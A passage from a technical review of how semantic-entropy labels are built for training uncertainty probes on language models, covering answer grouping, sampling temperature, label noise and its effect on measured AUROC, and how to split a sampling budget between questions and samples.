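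In the extreme case, every answer forms its own group, and the discrete semantic entropy of ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether they differ in a minor detail or have nothing in common. If this happens for more than half of the training questions, even a median cutoff fails, because the median is the highest possible value.

The problem has become more relevant with newer models. When asked to answer as briefly as possible, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words per answer and Phi-3-mini 4.9 across five question-answering datasets, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama-2-7B. A probe trained on labels from these answers could partly learn to predict answer length.

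To handle whole paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. A language model wrote questions that each claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. They grouped these answers with the original claim, computed the entropy, and averaged it over the claim's questions. This let them compare short answers instead of whole biographies, which can differ simply because one covers family and the other covers work. However, splitting the text into claims and writing the questions are two additional steps that can go wrong.

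### Measures that avoid hard groups

Another option is to use the similarities between answers directly instead of grouping the answers. Kernel language entropy, as McCabe and colleagues define it, gives each pair of answers a weight. Each direction of the comparison adds 1 to the weight for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The weights give a Laplacian matrix L, which describes how strongly the answers are connected. The method then computes the matrix e^(−tL), usually with t = 0.3, scales its eigenvalues λ to sum to one, and calculates the entropy −Σ λ ln λ.

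The table applies this definition and the two grouping rules to sets of three answers. The assumed verdicts about the three dates are the same as before, with "1 October 1998" implying "1998" but not the reverse.

| Three answers | Strict rule | No-contradiction rule | Kernel language entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equivalent | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| The three dates | 0 or 0.64 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Three unrelated protein functions | 1.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
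| All contradictory | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The kernel measure handles both difficult cases sensibly. It scores the dates almost as low as equivalent answers and the protein functions almost as high as contradictory ones, regardless of the answers' order. However, a cutoff chosen for semantic entropy would not work for the kernel measure because its values are on a different scale. Three equivalent answers score 0.73 instead of 0, and the minimum with ten answers is about 0.15.

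Nguyen and colleagues propose a simpler measure, semantic nearest neighbor entropy:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_j exp(f(a_i, a_j)/τ),

where f is the similarity of two answers and τ is a scale factor, usually 1. An answer with many close neighbors has a large inner sum and lowers the score. The formula becomes discrete semantic entropy if f has one suitable constant value for pairs within a group and is minus infinity for all other pairs.

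SNNE raised the average AUROC over five datasets from 0.79 to 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.84 for Phi-3-mini. The gain was only 0.01 for Llama-2-7B, which gives much shorter answers. This fits the idea that hard grouping works worse on longer answers, although the models differ in other ways too.

SNNE's default similarity measure is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap and is hard to defend as a measure of meaning. "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" score 0.5, and so do "1998" and "1 October 1998", although only the first pair conflicts. Nguyen and colleagues also used word overlap with the reference answer to decide whether an answer was correct. Varied wording could therefore both raise the uncertainty score and make a correct answer count as wrong, which would exaggerate how well SNNE detects errors.

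The two studies also rank the uncertainty measures differently. McCabe and colleagues put kernel language entropy among the best of eleven methods and SNNE sixth, with discrete semantic entropy below both. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same kind of kernel measure did not beat discrete semantic entropy on average for any of six models. The first study used full-sentence answers and had a language model judge correctness, while the second used short answers and judged correctness by word overlap, so the best measure may depend on the setup. Neither study trained a probe on these scores.

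### Grouping with embeddings alone

Another method still puts each answer in exactly one group but doesn't use an entailment model. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) embed each answer together with its question and cluster the vectors with K-medoids, which builds each group around one of the answers. They try different numbers of groups and reject any clustering with a group that is too loose. Among the rest, they prefer compact groups that are far apart, and they stop adding groups when the improvement becomes small.

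The method had the best or tied-best AUROC in 15 of 20 model-dataset combinations, but the margins were small. For Falcon-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-7B, the difference from ordinary semantic entropy ranged from −0.010 to +0.017, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. All four models tested have about seven billion parameters and are several generations old.

The need to tune thresholds makes the method less attractive for labeling a probe's training data. Raveendran and colleagues tuned two thresholds for every combination of model and dataset to maximize AUROC, which requires an answer key. The best limit on looseness ranged from an average of 0.11 for Falcon to 0.23 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, so copying a value from another model would be risky.

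The other problem is that the search starts at two groups, and the method uses a single group only when the embeddings are practically identical. If nine answers are "Paris" and one is "The capital is Paris", it has to split them into at least two groups. It also never puts ten different answers in ten separate groups. These limits matter little for ranking answers, but they distort the labels of the most certain and most uncertain questions.

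### Grouping programs by what they do

Code allows a firmer test of equivalence because it can be run. If two deterministic programs return different outputs for the same valid input, they are not equivalent. Producing the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs is also a transitive relation, so the order in which programs are compared cannot change the groups.

The remaining errors are mostly false merges, because two programs can agree on every tested input and differ on an untested one. Symbolic execution, which Rakasi and colleagues used to label their probes, reduces this risk, but it often cannot cover every path through a program with loops. False splits are still possible if the comparison treats harmless differences in output format as different behavior.

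Even with better grouping, the probes did not reliably predict whether a program passed its tests. Average token entropy, which needs no grouping, correlated more strongly with passing than the probe's score did for Llama-3.2-3B (−0.42 against −0.20), but more weakly for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (−0.23 against −0.48) and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B (−0.22 against −0.42). Rakasi and colleagues do not report the correlation for the sampled entropy itself, so the experiment does not show whether the problem lay in the labels or the probes.

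## How the sampling temperature changes what the label measures

Even with unlimited samples and perfect grouping, an entropy label would depend on how the developer sampled the answers. It measures the model together with its sampler, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, treats a change of temperature as implicitly constructing a different model. Two probes trained on identical hidden states can learn to predict different entropies if one developer sampled the answers at temperature 1 and the other at 0.5.

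### Close rivals and rare answers

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Memories*, give the standard formula. The model computes a score s for every possible next token, and sampling at temperature T uses the probabilities softmax(s/T). This is the same as raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T).

Suppose a question has two possible answers that differ in one token, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these to 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.99 and 0.01.

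| Temperature | Main answer | Other answer | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten answers agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 0.958 | 0.042 | 0.173 | 65% |
| 1.0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.325 | 35% |
| 1.2 | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.402 | 23% |

Changing the temperature can reverse which of two questions has the higher entropy, but only if at least one has more than two possible answers. Suppose one question has two equally likely answers, and another has a main answer with probability 0.8 and twenty wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. At temperature 1, the second question has the higher entropy (1.10 nats against 0.69). At 0.5, the first stays at 0.69 and the second falls to 0.03. A low-temperature label mostly measures whether the most likely answers are close in probability, while a label from temperature 1 also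 reflects the number of rare answers.

Temperature also acts on tokens rather than meanings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" a probability of 0.2 each, and "Sydney" 0.4. Canberra has 60% of the probability at temperature 1 but only 43% at 0.5, because the lower temperature squares each probability before renormalizing, which reduces the share of an answer split over several wordings. The entropy over the two meanings rises slightly, from 0.67 to 0.68 nats. Lowering the temperature usually lowers a label, but it can also raise it or change which meaning is in the majority.

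### Two samplers can share a temperature of 1

Top-p and top-K limits remove unlikely tokens altogether. In the two-answer example, a top-p of 0.9 leaves only the main answer, so all ten samples agree and the label is 0. If the model instead spreads the remaining 10% evenly over a hundred wrong answers with different first tokens, top-p 0.9 cuts the exact entropy from 0.79 nats to 0. A top-K of 50 alone would cut it to 0.40.

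Kossen and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with both limits, while McCabe and colleagues sampled at the same temperature with neither. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) used each model's default settings, which were a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9 for LLaMA 2, and a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit for the other models. When models are sampled under different defaults like these, differences in their entropies partly reflect the sampling settings.

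Temperature and top-p also interact. In the sotorasib example, if the software applies temperature first, a temperature of 0.5 raises the main answer above 90%, and top-p 0.9 then removes all the others. If it applies top-p first, two answers survive and the entropy is 0.27 nats. Readers therefore can't reproduce a study's labels if it reports only the temperature.

A reasonable argument for truncation is that it reduces label noise from unlikely token choices. Suppose each token of a 20-token answer has a 1% chance of being an odd choice that the model would almost never make at a lower temperature. About 18% of answers will then contain at least one such token. Some of these tokens will change the answer's meaning and raise the label, although they have little to do with whether the model knows the fact. Truncation removes most of them, but it can also remove rare answers that reflect real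 uncertainty.

### Greedy states and sampled labels

The original probe recipe takes the hidden state and the answer checked for correctness from greedy decoding, but takes the label from answers sampled at temperature 1. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a study of confident errors, similarly combines ten answers at temperature 1 with one at 0.1. Sampling at 0.1 is nearly greedy for most questions, but not when the top two answers are almost equally likely. If their probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 at temperature 1, the model still gives the second answer 40% of the time at 0.1.

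The mismatch matters less for a probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, since that state is the same at every temperature. The state at the last token of the answer depends on the particular answer the model has processed, which may differ from the sampled answers.

There is a fairly strong case for decoding the answer greedily but computing the label from answers sampled at temperature 1. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so each question has one answer to check and one state to store. It would be useless for the label, because ten greedy answers would be identical and every entropy would be 0. Temperature 1 without truncation is the only setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so it seems the natural choice for finding alternatives that greedy decoding hides.

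The argument against is that a user who receives greedy answers never sees most of that variation. If a question has a 0.9/0.1 split and the main answer is right, greedy decoding gives the right answer every time, yet the label will often be above zero. The greedy answer can also belong to a minority meaning. In the Canberra example, greedy decoding picks "Sydney" because its first token is the most probable, though 60% of samples at temperature 1 would name Canberra. A high label is a useful warning there, but it measures how much the samples disagree with each other, not how many support the answer the user got.

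Temperature 1 is also less neutral than it looks for a chat model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Updates, Big Doubts* that training on human preferences concentrates probability on the preferred answer. The chat model's output distribution at temperature 1 may therefore already be about as concentrated as its base model's at a lower temperature.

Labeling at a different temperature from the one used in deployment seems acceptable if the developer wants to know whether the model had serious alternatives to its answer. If users will receive sampled answers, it makes more sense to label at the temperature used to sample them.

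### What changing the temperature did in experiments

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of temperatures (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2). At higher temperatures, there were generally fewer questions whose answers all fell into one group, but detection of wrong answers did not consistently improve.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.634 to its peak of 0.706, but reduced it on AmbigQA from its peak of 0.700 to 0.461, which is below chance. These scores are for a classifier that combines semantic measures with token probabilities, so they do not isolate entropy. On HotpotQA, the share of single-group questions fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. AmbigQA's questions have several valid readings. One asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include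 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction, so extra variety in the sampled answers may be correct.

These datasets have only about 200 questions each, and the noise is considerable. Pawar and colleagues generated GPT-4.1-mini's answers twice at temperature 1, and between the two runs the classifier's average AUROC changed from about 0.62 to 0.66 on HotpotQA and from 0.55 to 0.46 on AmbigQA (a small part of this comes from averaging differently). The HotpotQA gain from temperature is therefore not much larger than the difference between runs. The AmbigQA drop from temperature is harder to attribute to noise.

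Hu and colleagues isolated semantic entropy itself, with ten answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Before any fine-tuning, the results were:

| Score | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| SelfCheckGPT (support for the main answer among the samples) | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |

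Semantic entropy's score varied by only 0.01 across temperatures. The same model averaged 0.815 over three random seeds at temperature 1, so about half of that range could be chance. SelfCheckGPT gained three times as much as semantic entropy from the higher temperature, so the best temperature for one uncertainty measure may not be the best for another.

Simhi and colleagues counted how many of a model's errors on questions it could otherwise answer correctly had low semantic entropy. At temperature 1, the share for Mistral-7B was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions. Sampling at 0.5 gave more of these low-entropy errors for the Mistral models. This is expected from the formula, since a lower temperature makes both right and wrong answers look more certain. The result shows that a low-entropy label is weaker evidence of reliability at 0.5, but not that sampling at 0.5 ranks answers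 worse.

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tested four sampling temperatures using a different measure from the probe's label: whether entropy moves in one direction through a model's reasoning steps. The accuracy gap between reasoning that passed this check and reasoning that failed it was 23.1 points at temperature 0.3, 16.6 at 0.5, 21.9 at 0.7 and 14.4 at 1.0. These gaps show no peak in the middle, although the paper takes the common view that low temperatures understate uncertainty and high ones add irrelevant noise, which would favor an intermediate temperature. With 300 questions, each gap has a standard error of roughly six points, so the results are too imprecise to rank the four settings.

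These experiments tested sampled scores as detectors, and none trained a probe on labels from several temperatures. Hu and colleagues did train probes, but to predict correctness, and they compared temperatures only for the sampling methods.

The detector results are a poor substitute for comparing probes trained at different temperatures, because semantic entropy can rank answers equally well at two temperatures even when many questions fall on different sides of a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.3 nats, the exact entropy of the 0.9/0.1 question is "high" at temperature 1 and "low" at 0.5. To run the missing experiment, a developer could label the same questions at both temperatures, train one probe on each set of labels using the same greedy hidden states, and compare how well the two probes find wrong answers. For 2,000 questions, this takes 20,000 extra sampled answers.

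### When nearly every question forms one group

A low temperature, or a model that is confident even when wrong, can leave almost every question with an entropy of exactly 0. If all the sampled answers fall into one group for 89% of questions, as on HotpotQA in the sweep, a training set of 2,000 questions contains only about 220 with any disagreement. At 79%, it contains 420. The median entropy is then 0, so a median cut can't split the questions into equal halves. A cut near 0.5 nats makes the "high" class even smaller than the set of questions with any disagreement, because the entropy is only 0.33 nats when one answer in ten differs.

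The small class is also unstable. If 1,000 questions all had the 0.9/0.1 split and any disagreement counted as "high", ten samples per question at temperature 1 would label about 651 of them high, and 424 of those would be high again in a second draw. At temperature 0.5, about 115 would be high in the first draw and 13 in both. The probe would mostly be learning which questions happened to produce a stray answer.

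Simhi and colleagues' knowledge check suggests that answers rarely vary between right and wrong at a low temperature. They generated one greedy answer and five at temperature 0.5 for each question. Across three models and two datasets, only 3.4% to 5.3% of questions had both right and wrong answers. This understates how often answers disagreed, since six wrong answers can all differ from one another.

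Raising the temperature does not always solve the problem. Pawar and colleagues found that at temperature 1, the sampled answers formed a single group for between 39% and 99% of questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset. The 99% was for summaries of financial texts full of similar names and figures, where semantic entropy scored about 0.5, no better than chance. Some of these single groups may be false merges, because the method grouped answers by embedding similarity. Kuhn and colleagues found that very high temperatures also make grouping less accurate.

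Before labeling a full dataset, a developer should sample answers to a few hundred questions at two or three temperatures and count the questions at each temperature whose answers all fall into one group. A second set of answers at the chosen temperature would show whether the "high" class is stable.

### Mixing temperatures

Another option is to draw the temperature at random, so that the result does not depend on a single setting. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, a paper on robust sampling for uncertainty estimation that is cited in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025).

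In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), a model writes one logic program at each of a series of temperatures. The paper also defines schedules that concentrate on middle or low temperatures. It argues that repeating a few fixed settings yields many similar programs and leaves gaps between them. This is reasonable if the goal is diverse programs, but an entropy label also needs answers in the right proportions.

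With a mixture of temperatures, the developer still has to choose the range. For the 0.9/0.1 question, drawing equally from temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2 gives an exact entropy of 0.37 nats, while drawing equally from 0.5 and 1 gives 0.22. If the temperature is chosen randomly and independently for each answer, all ten answers come from one mixed distribution, and the usual small-sample corrections still apply. With a fixed schedule, each answer comes from a different distribution, which those corrections do not allow for.

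Gao and colleagues vary the temperature within an answer. Their method identifies filler tokens, such as those that repeat the question. When it reuses these tokens from earlier answers, it multiplies their scores by 1.4, which lowers the temperature from the default 0.8 to about 0.57. Together with a rule that fixes tokens the model is already confident about, this changed semantic entropy's AUROC by at most one point in six combinations of model and dataset. The method was designed for speed, but it might also suit labeling because it reduces variation in wording, a source of false splits, while leaving more randomness in the words that carry the answer.

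## How much label error reaches the trained probe

An entropy estimate can be badly wrong without harming the probe, because training uses only the class, "high" or "low". An error matters only if it moves the question across the threshold. Even then, the effects of scattered wrong labels partly cancel over thousands of questions. Errors shared by many similar questions are more harmful, because a probe can learn them.

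### Where the threshold goes

Kossen and colleagues turned entropies into two classes because they wanted the probe to predict whether an answer is right or wrong, which is already a binary question, and because binary labels simplified the comparison with accuracy probes. Logistic regression outputs a probability, so the trained probe still gives graded scores.

Their "best split" borrows a rule from regression trees. It chooses the threshold γ that minimizes

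Σ_low (H − m_low)² + Σ_high (H − m_high)²,

where m_low and m_high are the average entropies below and above γ. Take six questions with entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.61, 1.70 and 2.03 nats. A cut after the fourth gives a total squared error of 0.27, while an even split after the third gives 1.23, because it puts the 0.61 question in the same class as the 2.03 question. On real data the even split (the median cut of Phillips and colleagues) did only slightly worse. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which detects errors in models that answer from retrieved documents, uses a preset threshold instead.

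Bias in the entropies affects these rules differently. If every entropy is too low by the same amount or the same percentage, the best split moves down with them and no label changes. A median split is more robust, because its labels stay the same under any distortion that keeps the questions in order. With a preset threshold, all of these distortions can change labels, so a developer who copies a threshold should also use the same number of samples.

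Unfortunately, the bias of small samples is not uniform. Compare two questions:

- Question A has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its exact entropy is 0.50 nats.
- Question B has a main answer with probability 0.9 and a hundred equally likely wrong answers that share the rest. Its exact entropy is 0.79 nats.

With ten samples, the average estimate is 0.44 for A and 0.32 for B. This reverses their order, so no threshold can correct these labels on average.

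With a threshold of 0.55 nats, A should be "low" and B "high". The table shows how often each gets the wrong label:

| Sampled answers | A wrongly "high" | B wrongly "low" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 26% | 92% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% |
| 20 | 37% | 68% |
| 50 | 29% | 62% |
| 100 | 19% | 50% |

Label error on Question A comes mostly from chance. The rarer answer's true share is 20%, but with ten samples the estimate crosses the threshold if that answer appears three or more times. With 20 samples, the label is slightly more likely to be wrong, because five appearances are enough to cross, and 25% is closer to the true share than 30% is. Bringing the error rate down to 5% would take roughly 300 samples.

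The labels for question B are biased. B lies much further from the threshold than A, but its ten-sample label is "high" less often (26% of the time, against 32% for A).

Most questions are easier to label than these two. With ten samples, a question whose two answers have probabilities 0.97 and 0.03 gets a wrong label about 0.3% of the time, and one with three equally likely answers gets a wrong label about 0.6% of the time. The overall share of wrong labels depends on how many questions lie near the threshold or have many rare answers, and the probe studies do not report this share.

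### Dropping or softening the doubtful labels

For long answers, Kossen and colleagues removed the training questions whose entropies fell between the 55% and 80% quantiles, leaving 750 of 1,000 questions. They did this to give the probe clearer examples of high and low entropy. Removing the questions produced a mild gain, but it did not help the accuracy probes, and the researchers found it unnecessary for Llama-3-70B.

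The two example questions suggest that the gain was mild because filtering removes chance errors near the threshold but leaves the bias in place. Suppose the removed band runs from 0.45 to 0.70 nats. With ten samples, question A then never gets a wrong label, because every split that would have made it "high" falls inside the band. But B's estimate is usually 0 or 0.33, well below the band. When B stays in the training set, its label is wrong about 91% of the time, up from 74% without the filter.

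They also tried soft labels, passing each entropy through a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) centered on the best-split threshold. A question just above the threshold gets a label just above one half. Soft labels showed no improvement in early results, so they kept the hard labels.

Random error already softens hard labels on average. Among a hundred questions like A, about 32 would be labelled "high" and 68 "low", and a probe that cannot tell these questions apart learns a score near 0.32 for all of them. A soft label mainly reduces the noise in learning that average. Cao and colleagues got better results with soft labels, but their labels also measured the model's assessment of its own answer.

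### What wrong test labels do to the measured AUROC

Wrong labels in the training set can change the probe, while those in the test set change only its measured score. The effect on the score has an exact formula if the errors are random within each class.

Let α be the share of questions labeled "high" whose exact entropy is low, and β the share of those labeled "low" whose exact entropy is high. Let A be the probe's AUROC against exact labels. AUROC compares pairs of questions, one labeled "high" and one labeled "low", and these pairs are of four kinds:

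| "High" question is really | "Low" question is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the "high" one scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | low | (1 − α)(1 − β) | A |
| high | high | (1 − α)β | 1/2 |
| low | low | α(1 − β) | 1/2 |
| low | high | αβ | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives

A_noisy = (1 − α − β)A + (α + β)/2.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this relation differently, by writing AUROC as an average of error rates over thresholds. If α and β are both 0.1, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.82 on the noisy labels, and a perfect probe scores 0.90.

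In the formula, α and β are the fractions of each labeled class that are mislabeled, which can differ a lot from the chance that a label flips. Suppose 20% of questions have high entropy and every label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Then 18% of all questions are correctly labeled "high" and 8% are wrongly labeled "high", so α is 0.31, while β is only 0.03. The probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.77. The same flip rate lowers the score more when one class is rare, which happens when a model answers nearly every question consistently.

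Since A_noisy increases linearly with A, random label errors do not change which of two probes is better, at least given enough test questions. Menon and colleagues (2015) show that the same holds for training, where a method that maximizes AUROC on the noisy labels also maximizes it on the exact ones. Their result requires a model flexible enough to represent the best ranking, and training approaches that ranking more slowly with noisy labels. Their bound on the remaining shortfall grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α − β), or 1.25 in the example. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar result but warns that label errors can still affect learning when data are finite.

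### Why errors near the threshold break the formula

The derivation assumes that a probe scores mislabeled questions like other questions of the same true class. This is usually false when the labels come from sampled entropies. Question A gets the wrong label because its entropy is close to the threshold, and a good probe would give it a middling score for the same reason.

Suppose, for example, that the questions are split equally among clearly low, borderline low, borderline high and clearly high. Clear questions always get the right label and borderline ones get the wrong label 20% of the time, so α and β are again 0.1.

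A probe that ranks the four groups correctly has a true AUROC of 1. The formula predicts a measured AUROC of 0.90, but the actual measured value is 0.95 because the mislabeled questions are in the middle of the ranking, where their wrong labels make fewer pairs appear misranked. Using the formula to correct 0.95 would give 1.06, which exceeds the maximum possible AUROC of 1. For a weaker probe that can't separate the two borderline groups, the true and measured AUROC are both 0.875. Label errors don't lower its measured AUROC because they occur in the two groups it can't separate.

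Applying the formula to such errors therefore overstates how good the probe is. Label noise also shrinks the difference between the two probes from 0.125 to 0.075, so an experiment needs more test questions to detect the difference.

A better calculation starts from the chance η that a question would get the label "high" in a fresh set of samples. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove that the highest AUROC any model can reach is

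AUC* = 1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2θ(1 − θ)),

where η and η′ belong to two randomly chosen questions and θ is the overall share of "high" labels. For the four groups, η is 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and the formula gives 0.95, matching the direct count. It works for errors near the threshold and for random ones.

A developer could estimate the ceiling by drawing 100 answers to each of several hundred test questions and dividing each question's answers into ten sets of ten. The share of a question's sets that are labelled "high" is an estimate of its η. If the ceiling is 0.95 and the probe scores 0.80, unstable test labels cannot explain most of the shortfall. If the ceiling is 0.83, the probe is already close to the best possible score. Ten sets give only a rough η for each question, but Ushio and colleagues offer a method for working with distorted or noisy values. The ceiling accounts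 only for chance variation in the labels, so it misses errors on questions that get the same wrong label in every set.

### Errors that average out and errors that a probe learns

Random label flips in the training set pull a probe's scores toward 0.5. If the exact chance of "high" among questions with similar hidden states is η, and a share ρ of labels flips at random, the chance of a "high" label becomes ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η. With ρ at 0.1, a chance of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a chance of 0.1 becomes 0.18. The scores are no longer accurate probabilities, but their order stays the same, which is enough for a system that only ranks questions.

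*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends this to errors that cluster near the boundary between the classes. It proves that such errors leave the ranking unchanged if the chance of a flipped label is highest at the boundary and falls on both sides, and if the difference between the two classes' flip chances meets a technical condition. Random errors in sampled entropy roughly fit this description. The errors on question B do not, because B lies further from the threshold than A and gets a wrong label more than twice as often.

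Their experiments give an idea of how much noise a linear model can take. They trained one to tell handwritten zeros from nines, with labels that flipped more often for digits near the boundary, and tested it on correct labels:

| Training labels flipped | Accuracy on correct labels |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 99.4% |
| 12% | 98.5% |
| 27% | 89.9% |
| 38% | 74.1% |

The task was easy because the digits that a straight boundary could not separate by a clear margin had been removed first. A probe has a harder task, and its training data is not filtered this way, so the exact figures do not carry over. The pattern is probably still informative: errors in a tenth of the labels do little harm, but errors in a third do more.

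Menon and colleagues (2016) cite a proof by Long and Servedio that even purely random label flips can reduce a linear model to little better than guessing when it is trained with a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. The proof concerns bad cases, and a linear model can also do well under noise, as it did on the digits. The robustness of a linear probe therefore needs to be tested rather than assumed.

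*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested whether label errors do more harm near the decision boundary than elsewhere, as they could because those labels determine where the boundary goes. It used logistic regression on data about breast tumors, banknotes and telescope signals. The model chose up to 120 examples to label, preferring those it was least sure of. With about the same share of wrong labels, errors concentrated on difficult examples were not reliably worse than random ones. On the telescope data they were less harmful at two noise rates, by 1.4 and 1.9 points of balanced accuracy. This is only weak evidence about probes, because these datasets have 4 to 30 features and a hidden state has thousands, but it is consistent with the mild effect of filtering.

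If the label error is systematic, however, more training questions only make the probe learn it more thoroughly. The yes-no questions in BioASQ show how a probe can score well by learning such a pattern. Suppose 40% of a dataset's questions are yes-no questions, and 10% of these and 80% of the others have high entropy. A probe that detects only whether a question is yes-no then has an AUROC of 0.84 on the whole dataset, but 0.5 within either type.

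These labels can be free of noise. The entropy of two possible answers is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the threshold is above that value, a model that guesses at random on every yes-no question gets the label "low" every time, which is correct by the definition of entropy. The probe has learned a property of the question instead of the model's uncertainty. That property may even help to find errors, because a blind guess is right about half the time on a yes-no question and almost never on an open one.

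The shortcut does not explain all the results on BioASQ. BioASQ was the only one of the four datasets with many yes-no questions, so probes trained on the other three had little chance to learn the shortcut. But those probes had a particularly large lead over accuracy probes when Kossen and colleagues tested them on BioASQ.

Real label errors can create similar shortcuts. If the entailment model repeatedly treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, questions that ask for a date will too often get the label "high". A probe can learn to predict "high" for these questions, and its predictions will be scored as correct if the test labels come from the same entailment model. Errors shared by the training and test labels can thus raise the measured AUROC, although random errors in the test labels lower it. A high AUROC on test labels from the same model is therefore poor evidence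 that the labels are accurate.

Experiments with correctness labels give some direct evidence that the source of the labels affects probe quality. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Qwen-3-8B with labels from three automatic graders: word overlap, a model that scores factual agreement, and a language model judge. The judge's labels consistently gave the best probes across three question-answering datasets. Word-overlap errors depend on how an answer is worded, so they do not average out.

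A developer can look for shortcuts by computing AUROC separately for each answer type, such as yes-no, date or name. If the probe does well overall but poorly within each type, it has mostly learned to distinguish the types. Relabeling part of the test set with a different entailment model, or by hand, would reveal errors that training and test labels share.

### More questions or more answers per question

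A budget of 22,000 generated answers is enough to label 2,000 questions with ten samples each, plus one greedy answer per question. The same budget could instead label 3,667 questions with five samples each, 1,048 with 20, or 218 with 100.

A rough calculation favors using more questions, as long as the label errors are random. If a share α of the "high" class and a share β of the "low" class are wrong, the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes is multiplied by 1 − α − β. Measuring this smaller difference with the same relative precision takes 1/(1 − α − β)² times as many questions. With α and β both at 0.1, 2,000 noisy labels are worth about 1,280 perfect ones.

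Doubling the samples to 20 per question would leave only 1,048 questions, and the developer would be worse off even if that removed every label error. Under this calculation, doubling can help only if α + β starts above about 0.28. Dropping to five samples would help as long as α + β stayed below about 0.41.

The calculation leaves out bias, which is the main argument for more samples. Question B gets the wrong label 92% of the time with five samples and 50% of the time with 100. Extra questions like B would only add more labels that are wrong in the same direction. The supply of questions can also be limited. A hospital may have only a few hundred real queries of the kind it cares about, and once it has used them all, it can only add more samples per question.

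Pooling all the sampled answers into one label is safer than making several labels and taking the majority, a common way to combine labels from human annotators. Suppose a developer draws 50 answers, makes five separate labels from ten answers each, and takes the majority. This lowers the error rate for question A to 19%, compared with 29% from pooling all 50 answers, but raises it for question B to 88%, compared with 62% from pooling. Voting helps only if each label is right more than half the time, because it makes labels more consistent without reducing their bias. Pooling also reduces the bias.

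Each extra sample usually helps less than the one before. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how well agreement between sampled answers predicts whether an answer to a psychology question is correct. Averaged over three models, AUROC was 0.633 with two samples, 0.700 with five and 0.725 with eight. Combining agreement with the confidence the model states in words gave 0.755 with only two samples. These scores were computed at query time, but they suggest that adding a second kind of signal can improve prediction more than adding six samples.

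Extra questions have diminishing returns too. Srey and colleagues found that probes for Qwen-3-8B improved steadily with more training examples, but only modestly after 128 to 256. Their labels were correctness judgments rather than sampled entropies, and with noisier labels the gains would presumably take more examples to slow down.

For most developers, a default of ten samples per question and as many varied questions as possible seems sensible. If a pilot shows that the average entropy keeps rising well beyond ten samples, the budget should go to more samples per question instead. Drawing extra samples only for questions near the threshold makes little sense, because their errors mostly average out. Questions like B, which look certain after ten answers, are worse, and token probabilities might help to identify them.

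### Four reasons a probe falls short of sampling

Probes usually detect wrong answers less well than sampling does. This may be because the labels are noisy, the hidden state lacks the information, the probe is too simple to extract it, or the training set is too small.

Of two studies from the University of Oxford, the one with more samples and more training questions found a smaller gap. Phillips and colleagues used ten samples and 700 training questions and found a gap of 0.081 AUROC on TriviaQA. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* used 32 samples and 4,000 questions and found a gap of 0.045. The difference could come from better labels, the larger training set, or the three additional models tested in the second study, and these results don't show which of them mattered.

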